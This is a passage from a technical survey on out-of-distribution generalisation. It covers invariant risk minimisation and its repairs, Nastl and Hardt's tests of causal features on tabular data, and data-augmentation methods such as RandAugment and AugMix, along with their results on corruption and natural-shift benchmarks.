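IRMv1 needed the colour correlation to differ between domains, but not by much. When colour predicted the wrong label 20% of the time on average, a gap of five percentage points between the two domains was enough to raise accuracy above chance. As the gap grew, accuracy approached the 70.6% of a network trained on greyscale pictures.

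IRMv1 tolerated some instability in the relation between digit and label. When the digit's error rate differed by five points between the domains and colour's by ten, IRMv1 still reached 70.4% accuracy. When both differed by ten points, accuracy fell to about 50%, and when the digit's relation to the label varied more than colour's, IRMv1 began to rely on colour. The method seems to rely on whichever feature's relation to the label varies less, which is a reasonable criterion but not in itself a causal one.

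More classes made the task harder. With ten classes and ten colours, IRMv1 had a test accuracy of 58.6%, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training and 71.9% for the greyscale network.

IRMv1 lost its advantage when Choe and colleagues removed the label noise. Ordinary training then reached 92.7% on the reversed colours, while IRMv1 reached only 91.0%, even with 20 times as many steps as usual. The greyscale network reached 97.9%, which shows that colour still reduced accuracy somewhat. Many real datasets have fairly clean labels, so this case may be more representative than the original experiment. In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues find that IRM's performance can also degrade dramatically when the spurious correlation is very strong.

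Choe and colleagues also built a text version, in which a sentence's final punctuation mark replaces colour and the label is the sentence's sentiment. When the correlation between punctuation and sentiment was reversed, ordinary training reached 30.4% accuracy and IRMv1 reached 61.4%, almost the same as a model trained with equally noisy labels but without the added punctuation (61.5%). But they chose the settings with the highest worst-case accuracy across three test sets, one of which had the reversed correlation. The experiment therefore shows that good settings exist for text, but not that someone could find them without data from the new domain.

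### Repairs

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) removes the restriction to linear classifiers. Each training domain has its own classifier, and the model predicts with their average. The algorithm adjusts the classifiers in turn, each time lowering the averaged classifier's loss in that classifier's domain. The domains are the players in a game, which is at a Nash equilibrium when changing any one domain's classifier alone cannot lower the averaged classifier's loss in that domain.

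The paper proves that the equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. Changing one classifier can then turn the average into any allowed classifier, whatever the others are. If another average had a lower loss in some domain, changing that domain's classifier would produce it, so at equilibrium the average must be optimal in every domain. Because the equilibria match the invariant predictors, they include the same false invariants as full IRM when there are too few domains.

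The following table gives test accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over ten runs. One version of the game keeps the representation fixed and the other learns it.

| Dataset | IRMv1 | Game, fixed representation | Game, learned representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 62.8 ± 9.6 | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 49.1 ± 3.4 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST | 55.3 ± 12.4 | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 70.2 ± 1.5 |
| Colored Desprites | 51.8 ± 6.0 | 48.6 ± 3.1 | 50.0 ± 0.2 |
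| Fashion MNIST with noise patches | 63.9 ± 11.0 | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 61.5 ± 0.5 |

The main gain is stability, since average accuracy is clearly better on only one dataset. On Colored Desprites, all three methods are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so a small standard deviation there doesn't show that a method works well. Training accuracy also oscillates. In one experiment, it swung between 88%, when the model relied on colour, and 75%, when it mostly didn't. Ahuja and colleagues stop training when accuracy is low, using a threshold they choose by looking at the accuracy curve.

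In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) add an information bottleneck, a constraint that limits how much information the representation carries. They prove that it helps with key failures when the invariant features contain all the information about the label, and that it keeps IRM's successes when they do not. The cow example shows why the first case is difficult. If the animal's shape is always clearly visible, the whole photograph predicts the label equally well in every domain, so invariance alone gives no reason to discard the ground. Limiting the information does give a reason, because the ground adds nothing to the prediction. The same difficulty may explain why IRMv1 did not help Choe and colleagues once they had removed the label noise.

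Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces IRM's gradient penalty with the variance of the risks across domains. This works in the two-bit example. For the symmetric predictors considered there, the loss changes with β at a rate proportional to (b − a)(0.8(a + b) − 2). The losses are therefore equal only if a = b or a + b = 2.5, and the digit rule has the lowest loss among these solutions. But unlike IRM, risk extrapolation needs the correct rule to be about equally accurate in every domain, as the river example showed. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their counterexamples also extend to risk extrapolation.

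Some papers on causally motivated methods report gains on real data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) uses independence constraints to separate causes of the label from its effects. TCRI's average accuracy was only competitive with other methods', but it had the highest accuracy in the worst domain, which is the measure that causal arguments concern.

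### Do causal features generalise better on real data?

All these methods try to find stable features automatically. A more basic test is to let people choose the causes and check whether models that use only those features do better in new domains. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reports this test for 16 classification tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

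They sorted the features of each task using existing research and expert advice. A *causal* feature almost certainly affects the label, and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature. *Arguably causal* features include the causal features and any others that plausibly affect the label. *Anti-causal* features are effects of the label. In a diabetes task, for instance, 4 of the 25 features counted as causal (including education and former smoking), 17 as arguably causal and 6 as anti-causal (including high blood pressure). The domains in this task were groups of people of different races.

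For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of models, with 50 trials to tune each. They selected settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, so the new domains did not influence the choice. The main results are based on about 42,000 trained models.

- Using all features gave the best accuracy in both the training and the new domains in all 16 tasks, up to statistical error.
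- In 7 tasks, models with only causal features often did little more than predict the most common label.
- The drop in accuracy from old to new domains was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in 7 tasks. Causal features had a smaller drop only in the task of predicting hospital deaths, where the model predicted the most common label.
- Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all 5 tasks that had them.
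- Eight tasks had enough training domains for IRM, risk extrapolation, the information-bottleneck version of IRM and two other causal methods. None of these methods beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

People could have misclassified some features, so Nastl and Hardt also removed single features from the causal set, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Only one task, predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly, had subsets that beat the full feature set. All of those subsets left out the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of whether the pupil answers correctly.

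Medical researchers disagree about whether clinical prediction models should use anti-causal features. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes one approach that selects only causes of the outcome and another that selects the outcome's *Markov blanket*, a set of features that makes all other features redundant for prediction and can include effects. Nastl and Hardt's results support keeping the effects, at least for shifts like those in their data.

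As Nastl and Hardt stress, these findings do not refute the theory, which concerns only the worst case under arbitrarily large interventions and assumes that the model sees all direct causes. They also suggest that if domains merely reweight the same population, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This holds under covariate shift, where the weights depend only on the inputs. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* finds that in this setting IRM and ordinary training reach the same solution given unlimited data, so IRM offers no advantage.

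In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) object that the supposed causes were not stable across domains. They looked at the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models, using Nastl and Hardt's own plots of how each feature's relation to the label changes between domains. This relation changed the most for many features classified as causal, such as place of birth and race in an income task, and hardly changed for many non-causal ones. They argue that either the classification was wrong or unobserved factors affected both the feature and the label.

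The paper also includes a simulation in which the label depends on one "causal" feature and several "non-causal" ones. The model that uses only the causal feature performs better when the influence of the non-causal features reverses in the test data. Otherwise, the model that uses all the features performs better. The simulation adds little, because its outcome follows from the set-up. The formula that generates the labels also contains the "non-causal" features, so one could equally call them causes whose effect has changed.

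The objection explains why the causal models failed, but it is little help in choosing features. Nastl and Hardt had research and expert advice for every task and still did not find a stable set. If hidden factors usually make the observable causes unstable, knowing which features are causes is not enough to predict well in a new domain. Nastl and Hardt conclude that advocates of causal methods should provide real datasets on which these methods succeed. As candidates, they suggest predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

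## Invariance learned from data augmentation

Data augmentation needs neither several domains nor a list of causes, only a transformation T that leaves the label unchanged.

### How transformed copies produce invariance

At each training step, the software applies a random transformation to every picture and keeps the original label. Over many steps, the model therefore minimises

(1/n) Σ E_T[ℓ(f(T xᵢ), yᵢ)],

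which is the ordinary training loss averaged over transformed copies. Nothing in this formula compares f(T xᵢ) with f(xᵢ). The two outputs become similar only because they have the same target, yᵢ.

Suppose a network gives the label "cow" a probability of 0.99 for an upright picture and 0.90 for a tilted copy. Both classifications are correct, with cross-entropy losses of 0.01 and 0.11. Training will mostly raise the second probability, but the gradient shrinks as the probability approaches 1, so a gap between the two probabilities usually remains.

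Ideally, the learned invariance would be exact. If the transformations form a group and the loss is convex in the model's output, averaging the outputs over all transformed copies of an input never increases the augmented loss, so some invariant function has an augmented loss at least as low as any other function's. But the average of a network over 36 rotations is generally not a network of the same size, and training rarely reaches the minimum. The loss also constrains the model only at transformed copies of the training examples, so the invariance may not extend to unfamiliar inputs.

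Augmentation also has a statistical benefit, similar to the one that Elesedy and Zaidi calculated for averaging a fitted predictor. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) shows that averaging over transformed versions of an input reduces variance, and *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) applies this to estimates of a model's risk. Like Elesedy and Zaidi's result, both assume that transformed inputs are as common as the originals.

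### Penalties and built-in invariance

A consistency penalty adds the comparison that augmentation lacks. One version minimises

training loss + ν · (average of ½‖f(x) − f(Tx)‖²),

where f gives the *logits*, the raw class scores before their conversion to probabilities, and ν sets the strength of the penalty. A third option is an architecture that is invariant by construction, for instance one that applies the same weights to every rotated copy of the input and pools the results. This guarantees invariance for every input, including unfamiliar ones, but it requires knowing the symmetry in advance and uses more memory and computation. It also suits rotations much better than fog or a change of artistic style, which do not form a group.

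In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) compared the three options on MNIST digits in four orientations, leaving out the 9s because they look like rotated 6s. They trained small networks on 10,000 digits, with augmentation in every case. They computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a network's output, and checked whether the map turned with the digit.

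| Network | Accuracy | Change in logits under rotation | Similarity of saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant by construction | 94.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Augmentation gave almost the same accuracy as the invariant architecture, but the augmented network seems to have learned separate features for each orientation. The change in logits may exaggerate the difference, because adding the same number to every logit changes this measure but not the predicted probabilities. However, the saliency maps also differ widely between orientations.

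The penalty made the network nearly invariant but lowered its accuracy by 6.1 percentage points (3.1 in a similar experiment with translations). Moskalev and colleagues attribute this loss to a shortcut, in which the network satisfies the penalty by responding less to any change in the input, including changes that matter. Their proof, for a linear model, doesn't fully support this explanation. It shows that the model's greatest sensitivity can't increase, but in that model the penalty removes only the response to the difference between x and Tx. The evidence for a general loss of sensitivity therefore comes from their experiments with nonlinear networks.

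They also report that invariance learned from augmentation alone deteriorates quickly when the inputs shift, while invariance learned with the penalty holds up. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) found that learned invariance carries over "mildly" to corrupted images. The networks sometimes looked invariant on images from a completely different domain, but possibly only because they hardly responded to those images. Networks with random weights could be more invariant than trained ones.

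### From AutoAugment to RandAugment

Someone still has to choose the transformations and their strength, and the best choice varies between datasets. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018), in *AutoAugment*, point out that mirroring pictures helps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but not on MNIST. Their method automates the choice:

1. A controller network proposes a policy with five parts. Each part contains two image operations, each with a probability and a strength.
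2. A small network trains on pictures transformed according to this policy.
3. Its accuracy on held-out pictures serves as the reward for training the controller.
4. After about 15,000 policies, the method combines the best five.

With 16 operations, 11 probabilities and 10 strengths, there are (16 × 11 × 10)¹⁰ possible policies, or about 3 × 10³². The search took about 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10, even though it used only 4,000 of the 50,000 training pictures, and about 15,000 for ImageNet.

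Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019), in *RandAugment*, removed the search. RandAugment has a fixed list of 14 transformations:

- *Geometric:* rotation, horizontal and vertical shear, and horizontal and vertical translation.
- *Colour and tone:* contrast, automatic contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness, equalisation (spreading out the brightness values), solarisation (inverting bright pixels) and posterisation (using fewer brightness levels).
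- *Identity*, which leaves the picture unchanged.

For every training picture, the algorithm draws N transformations from a set of 14, with equal probability and repeats allowed, and applies them one after another at strength M. With N = 2, there are 14² = 196 possible sequences. N and M replace more than 30 learned parameters, and trying a few values on the real task is enough to set them. For CIFAR-10, Cubuk and colleagues tried five values of M and only one of N.

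Searching for augmentation settings on a small substitute task was also misleading, because the best augmentation strength increased with the size of the network and the size of the training set. The effect of training set size was less expected, since smaller datasets usually need more help against overfitting. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that strong distortion may obscure the signal when there are few examples.

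The table compares test accuracies. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and "default" means standard augmentation, such as flips and crops.

| Dataset and network | Default | AutoAugment | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet | 97.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| SVHN, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.3% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 | 84.0% | 84.4% | 85.0% |

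RandAugment also came close to AutoAugment at object detection on COCO (a score of 40.1 against 40.4, up from a baseline of 38.8). All these results come from the datasets' standard test sets, so they measure performance on the training distribution. Augmentation can have much the same effect as adding more data of the same kind. On SVHN, a smaller network reached 98.3% accuracy with RandAugment and 73,000 training pictures, and 98.2% with default augmentation and another 531,000 pictures.

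*RandAugment* leaves robustness as an open question. *AutoAugment* includes one relevant test, on newly collected pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes. A PyramidNet had an error of 7.7% on these pictures without AutoAugment and 4.4% with it. These errors were higher than those on the original test set by 4.6 and 2.9 percentage points, respectively. The result is encouraging, but the shift from the original test set to the new pictures is mild.

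The two papers also differ on which transformations help on CIFAR-10. AutoAugment's search mostly selected colour changes, while in RandAugment rotation raised accuracy most (by 1.3 points on average) and posterisation slightly lowered it. This may be because AutoAugment's networks were already trained on flipped and cropped pictures, whereas the RandAugment comparison used no other augmentation.

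### AugMix and corrupted images

Researchers have mostly used corrupted images to test augmentation under distribution shift. ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C apply 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, artificial fog and JPEG compression, to the ordinary test images, each at five strengths. The benchmarks are meant to measure robustness to corruptions not seen in training, so training on the same ones would invalidate the test. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on one distortion often fail on others.

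Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, therefore train on varied combinations of other operations, leaving out those that overlap with the test corruptions, such as changes of contrast and brightness. The algorithm changes a picture as follows:

1. Build three random chains of one to three operations each, and apply each chain to the original picture.
2. Average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights.
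3. Average this blend with the original, again with a random weight.

Long chains of operations can make a picture unrecognisable, and blending limits the damage. The algorithm does this twice for each picture and minimises

ℓ(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂),

where p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the predicted class probabilities for the original and the two altered copies. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the three predictions from their mean. If the network gives "cow" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the mean is 0.8 and the divergence is about 0.06. If it gives 0.6 three times, the divergence is 0, so this term rewards agreement whether or not the prediction is right. The label appears only in the first term, with the original picture.

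Hendrycks and colleagues tested the ingredients separately with a Wide ResNet. CIFAR-100-C is a similar benchmark with 100 classes.

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (flips and crops) | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain, with consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Blended chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Blended chains, with consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

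Most of the gain comes from the varied, blended pictures. The consistency loss lowers the error by a further 1.9 and 3.9 points. The full method did not reduce accuracy on clean pictures, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered their error from 5.2% to 4.9%. Moskalev and colleagues' penalty reduced accuracy much more, perhaps because they made it strong enough for the saliency maps to agree almost perfectly.

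On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the average corruption error, measured relative to that of AlexNet, an older network, from 80.6% to 68.4%. A generic random augmentation method, similar to RandAugment but with the strength of each operation drawn at random, lowered it only to 76.1%.

### When the corruption resembles the augmentation

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, ask whether excluding the test corruptions from training is a strict enough rule, since other augmentations can have similar effects. Blending shifted copies of a picture, for example, produces something like motion blur. In their experiment, networks trained with geometric operations did much better than the baseline on motion blur, although it was not in their training data. Networks trained with colour operations showed no gain.

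To measure such resemblance, they describe each transformation by the average change it causes in a network's last hidden layer, and take the distance from a corruption to the nearest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. They use the nearest rather than the average because a few similar training examples can be enough to make a network robust to a corruption. A network trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur performed well on impulse noise until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero.

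Mintun and colleagues trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Distance predicted error poorly for some corruptions, such as changes in brightness.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the strengths so that the new set was about as hard as ImageNet-C for a network trained with default augmentation, and fixed the selection procedure before looking at how the other methods performed. The table gives some of the ResNet-50 results. Patch Gaussian adds noise to random square patches, and DeepAugment distorts pictures by passing them through an image-processing network with randomly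 altered weights and internal signals.

| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Gain over default on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 and 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 and 9.4 points |

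Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian loses almost all its advantage on the new corruptions. It trains on images with added noise, and several of the original corruptions are forms of noise. AugMix keeps more than half its gain, probably because a wider variety of operations is more likely to include something similar to a new corruption. Even this result depends on which new corruptions are tested, since all the methods did better on one of the new noise types, but hardly any improved on two corruptions that add sparkles to the picture.

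Five other networks, whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation, showed no consistent increase in error on the new corruptions. This supports the explanation that error rises on the new corruptions because they resemble the training augmentations less, not because they are harder.

### Natural shifts

Software generates all these corruptions, so good results on them might not carry over to changes that occur naturally. To test this, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) collected four datasets in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Another dataset contains Google StreetView pictures of storefronts, with training pictures from the United States, Canada and Mexico and test pictures from France. The table gives the errors of a ResNet-50.

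| Test pictures | Baseline | AugMix | DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | 7.9% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Renditions of the same classes | 63.9% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| Storefronts, same countries as training | 27.2% | 26.6% | 30.5% |
| Storefronts, France | 56.7% | 55.4% | 59.1% |

Augmentation clearly helped with renditions, although combining the two methods lowered the error only to 53.2%. The error on ordinary photographs barely changed (8.0%), so the gain did not come from better accuracy on the training distribution. Augmentation also helped on 1,000 real blurry photographs, where every method that had worked on ImageNet-C worked again.

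On images from France, augmentation made little difference, and DeepAugment increased the error. Augmentation also helped little on the fourth dataset, which contains clothing photographed at unfamiliar sizes, angles and degrees of zoom. AugMix raised the average score under shift from 55.1 to 57.3, but it also raised the score on familiar pictures from 77.6 to 80.4, so the gap did not close.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that these methods help with changes in texture and other local details, but not with shifts such as geography. This fits the theory for exact invariance, because French storefronts differ in architecture and design from those in the training data, and no mixture of rotations, colour changes and distortions reproduces those differences.

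### Large pretrained models

Most of the networks in these experiments learned from ImageNet or smaller datasets. Many current vision models first train on far larger collections, which may already contain the kinds of picture that the tests treat as new. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, pretraining a larger network on about a billion Instagram pictures lowered its error on renditions from 57.5% to 24.2%, a much bigger gain than augmentation achieved. But Instagram is full of drawings and other renditions, so they may not have been out of distribution for this network. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on about 14 million labelled ImageNet pictures, which largely exclude renditions, lowered its error by only about one percentage point.

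Recent work does not settle whether augmentation still helps such models. *ForAug* (2025), which adds artificially composed pictures to ImageNet training, tested ten models with five augmentation pipelines. When the existing augmentation was weak or moderate, larger vision transformers gained more ImageNet accuracy, up to 6 percentage points. When it was strong, smaller models gained less. The paper also reports that robustness to distribution shifts generally improved. This is evidence that larger models can still benefit from augmentation, but the models were trained on ImageNet, not on a web-scale collection.

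*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares training algorithms with large pretrained models. Some algorithms, particularly augmentation, outperformed the large models when the shift did not involve a spurious correlation. The algorithms had no such advantage when their networks were trained from scratch, which suggests that augmentation and pretraining can complement each other. Spurious correlations were much harder to handle than the other shifts in the study.

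*Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) notes that pretrained models may also lack invariances that an application needs, that retraining them is prohibitively expensive, and that ordinary fine-tuning can distort their features. It proposes leaving the pretrained network unchanged and training small additional networks on its output, which could make augmentation practical for large models.

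*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness that "consistently improves" it. That is fair for the standard benchmarks, but Mintun and colleagues' results show that the size of the improvement depends heavily on the corruptions in the test. According to *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025), recent work on domain shift has found that augmentations designed for a particular shift are more effective than generic ones, but someone usually has to analyse the shift first.

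## Choosing which transformations to ignore

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as "feature removal". Each transformation makes some feature of the picture useless for predicting the label, so the model learns not to rely on it. If the practitioner is lucky, the removed feature is the spurious one and accuracy in new domains improves. In the first cow example, repainting the ground at random in every training picture lowers the accuracy of predictions based on the ground from 85% to 50%, which makes the animal's shape, at 80%, the best predictor. Mirroring the pictures would leave the ground's accuracy at 85%. Blurring them until nobody could recognise the animals would remove shape, the feature the model should use.

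### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) uses a causal model to choose augmentations, rather than leaving the choice to luck. In the model, a hidden cause, such as the country where a photograph was taken, influences both the domain and the label. Switzerland, for example, has more pastures than deserts and more cows than camels. The domain determines some features of the picture, a, such as the colours of the landscape, and the label determines others, b, such as the animal's shape. The picture is x = F(a, b), and a predicts the label only because of the hidden cause.

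An intervention on a would break that link, but it would mean carrying sand to a pasture before taking the photograph. An augmentation has the same effect if

aug(F(a, b)) = F(a′, b),

where a′ is a random new value. In words, editing the finished picture must give the same result as changing the scene beforehand and leaving b alone. Ilse and colleagues call this property intervention-augmentation equivariance. Checking it requires knowledge of how the picture came about, which the training data don't contain.

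Augmentation need not match the domain features exactly. In a simulated regression with five domain features and five label features, adding strong noise to all five domain features during training gave the same test error as leaving them out. Adding noise to three of them was enough to beat ordinary training, even when some label features also received noise.

Ilse and colleagues also propose a way to choose augmentations automatically:

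1. Train a classifier to predict the domain of a picture, using one augmentation from a list.
2. Measure its accuracy on held-out pictures from the training domains.
3. Repeat this for every augmentation, and keep the one with the lowest domain accuracy, plus any that are statistically tied with it.

The list contains ten common operations, including rotation, scaling, flips and changes of hue. The table gives average accuracy on domains not used in training (for Colored MNIST, the domain with reversed colours).

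| Dataset | Selected augmentations | Ordinary training | Selected augmentations | All augmentations together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Rotation | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Colored MNIST | Hue, translation | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS | Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

On PACS, most of the gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 72.2%. Sketches have no colour, so a model that relies on colour does badly on them.

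The last column matters more for choosing transformations. On two of the three datasets, using every augmentation was worse than using none. Random rotation alone drastically reduced performance on PACS. Rotating a picture of a horse preserves its label, but horses in photographs and drawings are usually upright, and the model can use that to recognise them. Ilse and colleagues conclude that preserving the label is not enough to make an augmentation good.

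The selection method has two weaknesses. The first is that the domains can be hard to tell apart. In Colored MNIST, the two training domains differ only in how often the colour agrees with the label. The colour matches the digit's group in 65% of pictures in one domain and 70% in the other, so even a perfect domain classifier would be right only 52.5% of the time. Choosing an augmentation depends on distinguishing that accuracy from the 50% expected by chance. This may be why the method also selected translation, which has nothing to do with colour. The second weakness is that the method does nothing to ensure that an augmentation keeps the information needed to predict the label. An operation that turned every picture black would hide the domain completely and be selected. Only a sensible list of candidate augmentations prevents this, and choosing that list again requires prior knowledge.

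### A theorem for a single training domain

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, prove that the right transformations can replace additional training domains altogether. Their premises are as follows:

1. The label is Y = m(g(X), η), where g(X) is the causal feature, such as the animal's shape, and η is noise.
2. The functions g and m are the same in every domain.
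3. The noise is independent of g(X) and has the same distribution in every domain.
4. We know a set of transformations that leave the causal feature unchanged, so that g(T(x)) = g(x) for every input x.
5. The set is rich enough that a finite chain of its transformations can turn any input into any other input with the same causal feature.

Everything else about the inputs can vary between domains, including the correlation between shape and background. The conclusion is that we can take one training domain, minimise the ordinary risk among models that satisfy h(T(x)) = h(x) for every T in the set, and obtain a model with the lowest possible worst-case risk over all the domains. (The theorem concerns the true risk in the training domain, so it assumes unlimited data.)

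The proof has four steps.

1. If two inputs have the same causal feature, a chain of transformations connects them. The model's output does not change along the chain, so it can depend only on g(x).
2. Among such models, the one with the lowest training risk gives the best prediction for each value of g(x).
3. That best prediction depends only on m and the distribution of the noise, which are the same everywhere. The model's risk at each value of g(x) is therefore also the same in every domain.
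4. Take any rival model and any domain. Construct a second domain with the same inputs, but with noise that is independent of the whole input. Backgrounds there add nothing to what the causal feature reveals about the label, so the rival can't do better than the invariant model. Since the invariant model has the same risk in both domains, the rival's worst-case risk is at least as high.

In the first cow example, the only transformation needed is swapping grass and sand. The best rule that ignores this swap classifies animals by their shape, and Montasser and colleagues' method picks the same rule.

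The premise about the noise holds in the example because cows and camels are equally common. Suppose that 90% of the animals in a new domain are cows, and that the blurred shape is still misleading in 20% of pictures of each animal. Then, of 100 pictures, 18 show cows that look like camels and 8 show camels that do. An animal that looks like a camel is probably a cow, so the invariant rule gives the wrong answer. The theorem therefore excludes label shift, unless the causal feature determines the label without error.

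Knowing the transformations is also a strong requirement. Wang and colleagues prove that the complete set of transformations that leave g unchanged determines g, up to a relabelling of its values, so someone who could list them all would in effect already know the causal feature. They argue that partial knowledge of the transformations is easier to get than a partial description of the feature itself. For example, we can't list the pixels that make up a cow's outline, because they differ from picture to picture, but we know that changing the background doesn't change the outline.

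Relying on chains of transformations also requires nearly exact invariance to each step. Wang and colleagues point out that invariance to a one-degree turn implies invariance to all 360 whole-degree rotations, since repeating the turn produces the rest. But if each turn can change a predicted probability by 0.005, 180 of them can change it by 0.9.

In practice, they replace the exact condition with a penalty and minimise

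(1/n) Σ [ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · max_T D(h(xᵢ), h(T(xᵢ)))],

where D measures the difference between two outputs. Taking the maximum means that the penalty falls on whichever transformation changes the output most.

In one of their tests, the colours of the digits and their backgrounds depend on the digit during training but are random at test time. The transformation replaces each coloured picture with its black-and-white original. This method reached 96.9% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for ordinary training, 15.8% for IRM and 28.1% for DANN. All the methods trained on the same coloured and black-and-white pictures, but only the new method's penalty compared each coloured picture with its own original, which comes close to directly penalising the use of colour. The result shows how much the right transformation can improve accuracy, but gives little guidance on how to find it.

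### Learning the transformation from several domains

With several training domains, a network can learn to turn pictures from one into pictures from another. For PACS, Wang and colleagues used CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two sets of pictures without matched pairs. A photograph of a dog might become a cartoon of the same dog, and the penalty then pushes the model to give both pictures the same output.

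Average accuracy on the held-out styles was 88.4%, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training, and accuracy on the hardest style rose from 79.3% to 84.3%. On VLCS the average rose from 77.5% to 79.3%. The figures for ordinary training come from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark, so the comparison isn't a single controlled experiment. Wang and colleagues also ran ordinary training themselves with the generated pictures added to the PACS data. The average was 85.7%, so most of the gain seems to come from comparing the two versions of each picture.

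Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, build a fuller theory around learned transformations. They assume that a function G produces all the differences between domains. An underlying picture X appears in domain e as G(X, e), and its label has the same probabilities in every domain. In their medical example, X is a group of cells and e determines the stain and the lighting at one hospital. The goal is the lowest worst-case risk,

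minimise over f the maximum over e of E[ℓ(f(G(X, e)), Y)].

If we consider only models with f(G(x, e)) = f(x) for every e, the risk is the same in every domain and the maximum disappears. What remains is ordinary risk minimisation under a constraint. Since no trained network satisfies the constraint exactly, Robey and colleagues allow an average inconsistency of up to γ. Each training step then works as follows:

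1. Split each picture into its content and a code for its domain, draw a new code at random, and generate a picture with the old content and the new code.
2. Measure the average difference between the model's outputs for the original and generated pictures.
3. Change the model's weights to reduce the ordinary loss plus λ times this difference.
4. Raise λ if the difference exceeds γ, and lower it (but not below zero) if it is smaller.

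In penalty methods such as IRM, a badly chosen λ can ruin training. The last step removes this problem because the user chooses how much inconsistency to tolerate, which is easier to interpret than λ, and the algorithm adjusts λ automatically.

Robey and colleagues prove that the procedure comes close to the best constrained solution if γ is small, the network is flexible and there is enough data. The proof assumes that G is known, but in the experiments an image-translation network learns G from the training domains. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that the learned G can't be expected to capture all the variation in unseen domains. They report gains of up to 30 percentage points over earlier methods on benchmarks that include Colored MNIST, PACS and Camelyon17. Colored MNIST violates their assumptions because its colours depend on the label, so the theory doesn't explain any gain on that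 dataset.

### Keeping what is useful about a domain

A model that ignores everything that varies between domains can lose useful information. Camera-trap photos from a Kenyan savanna and a Guatemalan forest have different backgrounds, and the background helps to identify a blurred animal because African elephants don't live wild in Guatemala. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) therefore sorts features by two properties.

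| Varies between domains? | Predicts the label in new domains? | Example from camera traps |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Shape of the animal |
| No | No | Direction the animal faces |
| Yes | Yes | Habitat |
| Yes | No | Number of trees in the background |

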